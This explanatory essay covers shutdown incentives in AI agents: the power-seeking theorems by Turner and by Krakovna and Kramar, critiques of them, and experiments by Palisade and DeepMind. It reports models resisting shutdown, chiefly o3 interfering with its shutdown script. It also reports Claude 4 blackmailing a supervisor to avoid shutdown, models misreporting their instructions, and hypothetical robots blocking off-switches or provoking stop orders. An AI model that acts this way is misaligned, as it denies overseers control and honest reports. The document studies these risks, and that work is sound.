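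He adds that agents may not be tempted if their prospects are already very good, as they are for many errands. A robot that has a 95% chance of delivering the coffee can gain at most five percentage points from absolute power. If it gets nothing when a bid for power fails, it won't accept a risk of failure above 5%. With γ = 0.99, a delay of six steps cancels the gain even if the bid is certain to succeed. In a similar example from Gallow, Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, and stopping to hoard resources or develop technology would only keep the person waiting. Being switched off on the way would be even worse than a delay, so survival is still useful in modest tasks like these, even when the other convergent aims are not.

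Tarsney says that real systems may turn out to have values that make them disinclined to seek power, and he doesn't claim that their goals are random. He represents ignorance by assuming that all permutations are equally likely, but people who assign a task know what the task is.

### Four versions of the errand

The single-goal argument applies directly to the assigned reward, so objections about weights and permutations don't affect it. One can still object that the reward may not describe the task accurately.

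| Task | Does a bare goal-state reward describe it? | Is there a reason to stop others from switching the robot off? |
|---|---|---|
| Be at the desk with the coffee for as long as possible | Yes | Yes, if the delay is short enough |
| Deliver the coffee once; nobody presses the switch before then | No | No |
| Deliver the coffee by nine o'clock | Only with a clock in the state, and not exactly | Only if there is time to spare |
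| Deliver the coffee unless told to stop | Only if stopping on request counts as the goal | It depends on the reward for stopping |

In all four, a robot that can still deliver the coffee makes a mistake if it switches itself off without being asked. The four differ in what they imply about other people using the switch.

If the robot is rewarded once, on delivery, and finishes before anyone would press the off switch, it has no reason to block the switch. With the reward e_g, it may have a reason. Suppose the office always switches the robot off in the evening, long after delivery. The robot can wait at the desk until just before closing time, go and block the switch, and return to collect reward indefinitely, even though the person wanted only one cup of coffee. With γ = 0.99, this is worthwhile if the round trip takes at most 68 steps, no matter how late closing time is.

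A deadline requires the state to include the time. If the robot must be at the desk with the coffee at exactly nine, as for an appointment, the goal is a single state that it can occupy for one step. "By nine" also allows earlier arrival, so either the state must record whether the coffee has come or the reward must cover several states. Suppose the robot is 10 steps away with 12 steps left, and there is no discounting. It would spend up to two steps blocking the switch to remove even a tiny risk of shutdown, but it would not spend a third, however large the risk, because it would then be late. Once it can no longer arrive in time, it is indifferent to shutdown.

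The average-reward theorem doesn't help with deadlines. A reward that comes once adds nothing to a long-run average, and while the clock is running there are no 1-cycles, because the robot can't be at the desk at 8:59 twice. The single-goal argument still works when rewards are discounted.

The stop order is the hardest to write down. One could penalize the robot for every step it keeps going after an order. It then obeys any order it receives, since being off is worth 0 and carrying on is worth less. But it still loses the coffee reward when it obeys, so it can have a reason to avoid hearing orders. If an order will come with probability p, and the robot can switch off its microphone in k steps, it gains by doing so when γᵏ > 1 − p, which is the same condition as for blocking the switch.

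Alternatively, stopping on request could count as success, with the same reward per step as being at the desk. A single goal state, "instructions carried out", then covers both. But a robot 20 steps from the desk would earn more if someone told it to stop, so it has an incentive to provoke that order if it can do so within a few steps, for example by driving into furniture. To remove the incentives to avoid and to provoke a stop order, the reward for stopping has to match what the robot would otherwise have earned, which again raises the difficulties of utility indifference.

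So a task can include obedience without making the robot neutral about whether people give orders. Clark makes a similar point about much more ambitious goals. An agent with a correctly specified goal of human welfare has no reason to destroy humanity, but it may still have reason to manage the few people who can override it, so that they keep their formal authority but never use it.

People often assign tasks in words, which carry conditions that nobody writes into a reward function. Russell imagines a superintelligent system that must cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours to run trials. Thorstad gave this task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and asked whether it would consider inducing tumours in people. It refused, on the grounds that the aim was to save lives and reduce suffering. This is some evidence that such a system doesn't interpret an instruction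 as a reward only for reaching a goal state. It is weaker evidence about what the system would do, because the question pointed out the harm. In Gallego's grid test, where nobody mentioned safety, a later model took the route across the off-switch button.

### From an incentive to a forecast

Clark's argument about human override has the same limits as the single-goal proof. His claim that a lower chance of override helps an agent achieve its goal holds only if other things are equal. He also excludes goals that depend on the welfare of the people who can override the agent, and cases where an override would correct the agent's mistake about the goal or how to pursue it.

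"Other things being equal" also means that people keep supplying what the agent needs. The coffee robot needs someone to charge it and stock the kitchen, so getting rid of everyone who could press the switch would also stop it from making coffee.

Clark concedes to Gallow that a direction without a magnitude "yields an incentive, not a prediction". The agent might remove the people who hold the override, influence them, make itself indispensable or comply, depending on the drawbacks of each option.

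A small example shows how much this leaves open. Suppose the coffee robot faces a 10% risk that someone will switch it off on the way, because it drives too fast. It can block the switch, which takes two steps and removes the risk, or slow down near people, which takes one step and cuts the risk to 0.5%. Relative to arriving on schedule with no risk, its prospects are:

| Discount rate | Carry on as before | Slow down near people | Block the switch |
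|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 | 0.900 | 0.985 | 0.980 |
| γ = 0.999 | 0.900 | 0.994 | 0.998 |

In both rows the robot gains by making shutdown less likely. The less patient robot does it by driving more carefully, and the more patient one by blocking the switch.

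## From optimal policies to trained systems

In the last example, the robot slows down or blocks the switch because its reward function makes that the best plan. The calculation doesn't cover how the robot came to act on its reward function. Developers usually produce such a system by training a neural network. Turner and colleagues left extending their theory from optimal policies to learned ones for future work.

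In the theorems, reward ranks plans, whereas in training an algorithm uses it to adjust the network. The network's later behaviour results from those adjustments.

REINFORCE, an early algorithm of this type, makes the actions the network has just taken more likely, in proportion to the reward that followed. Suppose the network is a single number x, and the robot drives to the desk with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and otherwise shuts down. Reaching the desk gives a reward of 1 and shutting down gives 0. With a learning rate of 1, a delivery adds 1 − p to x, so if x starts at 0, one delivery raises p from 50% to 62%. A shutdown leaves x unchanged because the algorithm multiplies the adjustment by the reward, which is zero.

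Shutdown is a mistake for an optimal agent because the reward at ∅ is zero, but that zero has no effect on this learner. The robot comes to favour the desk only because deliveries have strengthened that choice. (Many algorithms first subtract an average reward, which makes below-average outcomes less likely.) If nobody went near the off switch during training, none of the adjustments were made in response to blocking it.

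In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner makes the broader claim that training doesn't generally produce "reward optimizers", which he defines as agents that reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward. An agent that has learned to eat pizza, for example, would be a reward optimizer only if it preferred getting the reward without pizza to eating pizza without the reward.

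This alone doesn't refute the coffee argument. A robot whose goal is to put coffee on the desk, rather than to get reward, still can't deliver the coffee after being switched off. The argument fails only if training has given the robot a goal that shutdown doesn't hinder, or habits but no goal.

The claim is also narrower than its title suggests. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting it to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the network directly and don't plan with a model of the environment. These include REINFORCE and PPO, which developers have often used to train language models. The writer Gwern disagreed with him, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. In *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a reader of their exchange asked for proofs or experiments that would settle the question. A program that searches for the plan with the highest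 predicted reward seems to fit the theorems better than a network trained with REINFORCE.

### Turner's view of his own theorems

Turner at first defended the study of optimal policies. In an online exchange, a critic objected that the optimal policy for anything like the real world is impossibly complex. The critic said that people can say useful things about AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft*, without knowing the optimal way to play, and that a network trained from scratch on a random reward function would probably get stuck long before it learned to plan. Turner replied that people can see that most goals go better without shutdown, so a capable agent could see it too.

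He later withdrew this defence, writing that the critic had been right and that his own failure to listen was a serious error that had made his work much less useful. In his post on *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, he calls the focus on optimal policies "a red herring for alignment". He adds that the earlier paper treats reward as the agent's target "super strongly", and that the later one does so less strongly, because it covers learned policies.

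Turner still thinks the later results are informative about the default incentives of systems that "care about things", meaning systems that base decisions on how many diamonds or paperclips will result. He hesitated to publicize the results because he thought the usual worries about utility maximization were subtly misguided and that another theorem would reinforce those worries.

His original reply to the critic is stronger when applied to a single goal than to a count over goals. A robot can be far from optimal and still work out that it can't bring coffee while it is off. But it must have the goal of bringing coffee, and the reply doesn't show that training would give it such a goal.

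### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar assume that a trained agent has learned a goal and ask what follows. They represent the goal as a reward function, which may differ from the one the designers used, and divide the states into those the agent visited in training and those it didn't. A reward function belongs to the "training-compatible goal set" if the trained agent's action in every visited state is the best one under that function.

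In the video game CoinRun, the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin is always at the end of the level, so the agent's behavior fits both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set, with equal probability for each. They then put the agent in an unvisited state where one action is certain to shut it down. The theorem needs these further conditions:

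- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and no reward is negative.
- The agent can't get from the new state to any state it visited in training.
- There are n other states that the agent can be sure of reaching and then keep revisiting.
- The agent is patient enough that V, the expected discounted number of visits to each of these n states, is greater than 1.

In this model, the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, whereas in the earlier theorems it received that reward at every step it spent in ∅. V therefore measures how much more a reward is worth in a state the agent can revisit than in the shutdown state. If the agent can reach such a state in d steps and stay there, V = γᵈ⁻¹/(1 − γ). V exceeds 1 when γ is above ½ for a state two steps away, or above about 0.82 for a state 10 steps away.

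Now take a goal for which shutdown is best. Let r be its reward for the shutdown state and q its reward for one of the n other states. Since shutdown is best, r ≥ qV. After swapping r and q, shutting down is worth q and going to the other state is worth rV. If r is positive, then

rV > r ≥ qV ≥ q,

so shutdown is no longer best. The swap affects only unvisited states, and Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the new goal is still compatible with training. Each of the n swaps puts the high reward in a different place, so they produce n different goals. By the retargetability theorem, the goals that favour running outnumber those that favour shutdown by at least n to one, which gives the fraction n/(n + 1).

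Suppose someone carries a coffee robot trained in one office to the lobby of an annex it has never seen. From the lobby, it can shut down or enter any of three rooms, where it stays permanently. So n = 3 and the guaranteed fraction is ¾. With γ = 0.9, staying in a room is worth 10 times the room's reward. The table counts the ways to assign four rewards to the shutdown state and the three rooms.

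| The four rewards | Running better, if shutdown pays once | Running better, if shutdown pays every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 24 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| 100, 3, 2, 1 | 18 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | always a tie | always a tie |

If shutdown gives its reward only once, it is best only when that reward is more than 10 times the best room's. The fraction ¾ is therefore a minimum, apart from ties.

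The last row describes a robot that has learned exactly what its designers rewarded. If its goal is e_g and g is the desk in the old office, it can't get back to g, so every state in the annex has value 0 and the robot is indifferent to shutdown. The majority in the theorem comes from goals that reward places where the robot has never been.

The proof also seems to need a condition that Krakovna and Kramar don't list: the robot couldn't have gone to the annex on its own during training. If it could have, staying at the desk would have been a mistake under a goal that gives a reward of 100 in one of the rooms. The robot's behaviour in the office would then be inconsistent with that goal, and some of the swaps would lead outside the compatible set.

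### Whether training leaves new situations open

The counting theorems gave equal weight to every permutation of a reward function. Krakovna and Kramar give equal weight only to goals that fit the agent's training, so training constrains the goal, but only in states the agent has visited. They still assume the agent acts optimally for whatever goal it has learned. Clark says the result moves the idealization without removing it.

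In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad objects to these equal weights much as he objected to the counting theorems. People who have learned not to steal goats or garden snakes don't steal an unattended albino snake either, no matter how many ways they could misuse it. He cites research indicating that leading AI models also carry over what they have learned to new cases. He adds the technical point that "equally likely" has to be defined further, for example by limiting and rounding the rewards, when there are infinitely many reward functions.

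Even a little of this carrying over makes a large difference. Suppose there is an 80% chance that training teaches the robot to honour shutdown requests everywhere, and a 20% chance that it leaves the robot's behaviour in the annex entirely open. In the second case, the robot's goal is equally likely to be any of the four places there, three of which require it to keep running. If someone asks it to shut down in the annex, the overall probability that it keeps running is therefore 0.2 × ¾, or 15%. With 99 rooms the probability is 19.8%, and adding more rooms can't raise it above 20%.

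Krakovna and Kramar use CoinRun to show that agents can learn the wrong goal, but the example also gives Thorstad some support. The agent learned to run to the end of the level, a simple goal closely tied to what it had been rewarded for before. It didn't behave as if rewards in the new states had been assigned at random.

But a tendency to avoid shutdown could also carry over. In an online discussion of the theorem, a critic doubted that its assumptions hold for language models. One of the paper's two authors replied that a system that pursues whatever accompanied reward in training would probably still seek some power, since power often accompanies reward. Thorstad grants that current training may contain too few shutdown requests, and that adding more could improve safety. The theorem can't show which tendency is stronger, because it assumes neither exists.

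### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

Experiments with language models give more direct evidence. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) describes tests by Palisade Research, an organization that studies risks from AI. The researchers gave each model a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the model received a notice that the computer would shut down. The researchers counted how often models interfered with the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish the problems.

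OpenAI's o3 interfered with its shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. The researchers then told the models to allow themselves to be shut down. Three OpenAI models still sometimes interfered, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never resisted, with or without the instruction.

Some readers objected that the models had conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. Schlatter and colleagues therefore tried instructions that gave shutdown priority even if the task was unfinished. Resistance fell, but OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47% of tests with one of these instructions. Resistance rose when they moved the shutdown instruction from the user's message to the developer's, although OpenAI trains its models to give developers priority.

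*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Here the model had to submit all its answers at the end, and on its third request for a problem it learned that the next request would shut it down. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model made that next request immediately. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs per row.

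| Instructions and timing | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with a shutdown notice | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The team also ran the last three conditions on o3 and o4-mini, with 500 runs each, and both models complied every time. Rare resistance remains possible, because a resistance rate of 0.3% would still produce no cases in 1,000 runs about 5% of the time.

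Saving its work or submitting answers early also counted as non-compliance, so the 7% in the first row doesn't necessarily mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. Palisade had counted only successful interference.

Google DeepMind concludes that unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive does. Gemini's written reasoning fits this, since after the shutdown notice it included attempts to find ways to complete the task or keep its progress. In 33% of the non-compliant runs without advance warning, the reasoning also included the question of whether the notice was part of the real challenge. With the warning, there were fewer non-compliant runs, and 89% of them included this question.

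One reader objected that the instructions with the advance warning weren't very ambiguous, since a pupil told to let anyone take the pen during a maths quiz would have no reason to hide it. A member of the team replied that Gemini often took the warning to be part of a puzzle.

The wording of the instructions affects shutdown resistance in ways that are hard to predict. In the team's version of the test, Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than the team's own. One reader of Palisade's report rewrote the instructions as a scoring rule that gave the model points for the problems until a shutdown notice arrived, and for shutting down after that. Resistance fell to 0 in 100 runs each for o3 and o4-mini, and to 1 in 100 for codex-mini, though the reader had adjusted the wording using two of these models.

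Palisade has since tested more models, and Thorstad reports that a 2026 paper by Schlatter and colleagues covers thirteen. At first, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the instruction was clearer, and in 2% when it was told that shutdown had priority over every other instruction. Thorstad reads most of the results for the twelve models other than Grok 4 as evidence against widespread resistance. He also notes that the models would have caused no significant harm by carrying on in this test.

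In February 2026, Palisade Research demonstrated shutdown resistance in a physical robot controlled by a language model. In simulated trials, explicit instructions to allow shutdown again reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, an account of a one-week replication, leaves open whether resistance can return after the instructions are clarified.

### What the tests can show about the theorems

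These models learned from large amounts of text and many later tasks, not from a reward for reaching one state. They were given the goal of solving the maths problems in words. The tests can therefore show whether a model acts as though it had that goal, but not what a network would learn from the reward e_g.

If we treat the maths task as the models' assigned goal, their behaviour matches what the single-goal argument predicts. They often resist shutdown before the end, when it would prevent success, but comply after the answers are in, when it no longer affects success. Resistance mostly disappears when the instructions make accepting shutdown more important than the answers, which changes the goal itself.

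A model could produce the same pattern without weighing consequences. Much of its training has strengthened a habit of solving problems and getting around obstacles, and it may apply that habit to a shutdown notice as it would to a software error. When Palisade asked models why they had interfered with shutdown, their answer was often that they did it to finish their tasks. But some gave false accounts of their instructions, so these explanations are weak evidence.

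Readers of the DeepMind report disagreed about how much to worry even if the models do reason from the task. One argued that the theory of instrumental convergence predicts exactly this, since a system doesn't need a lasting desire to survive if it can work out in each task that shutdown would get in the way. A member of the team agreed that the models reason this way, but distinguished this from a preference for survival that persists across tasks. People can add a rule that shutdown always has priority if the goal comes from the instructions, but such a rule may not help if the goal comes from training.

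Evidence for a preference that persists across tasks is mixed. Palisade found more resistance when it told models that they would never run again, which shouldn't matter to a system concerned only with the current problems. But Palisade calls that message unrealistic and thinks the models probably recognized it as fiction. The prospect of replacement had no effect under DeepMind's clarified instructions. In another experiment Thorstad describes, Claude 4 found fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. One reader of DeepMind's report pointed out that Anthropic, which makes Claude, had seen such resistance even without assigning a specific goal.

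None of these experiments tests how many goals favour survival. The thirteen models all had the same maths problems, so they aren't thirteen members of an orbit, and 79 runs out of 100 measures only how consistently one model behaves. To test Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, one could train many agents to reach a goal state, move them to unfamiliar surroundings and vary the number of rooms they can settle in. If the equal weights are right, the share that shut down should be at most 25% with three rooms and 10% with nine, leaving ties aside. If agents carry over a general tendency to avoid or accept shutdown, adding rooms should make little difference.

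A reader of the DeepMind report proposed a simpler experiment that replaces the maths task with a goal developers have trained into the model. A member of the team expected resistance to be stronger in that case.
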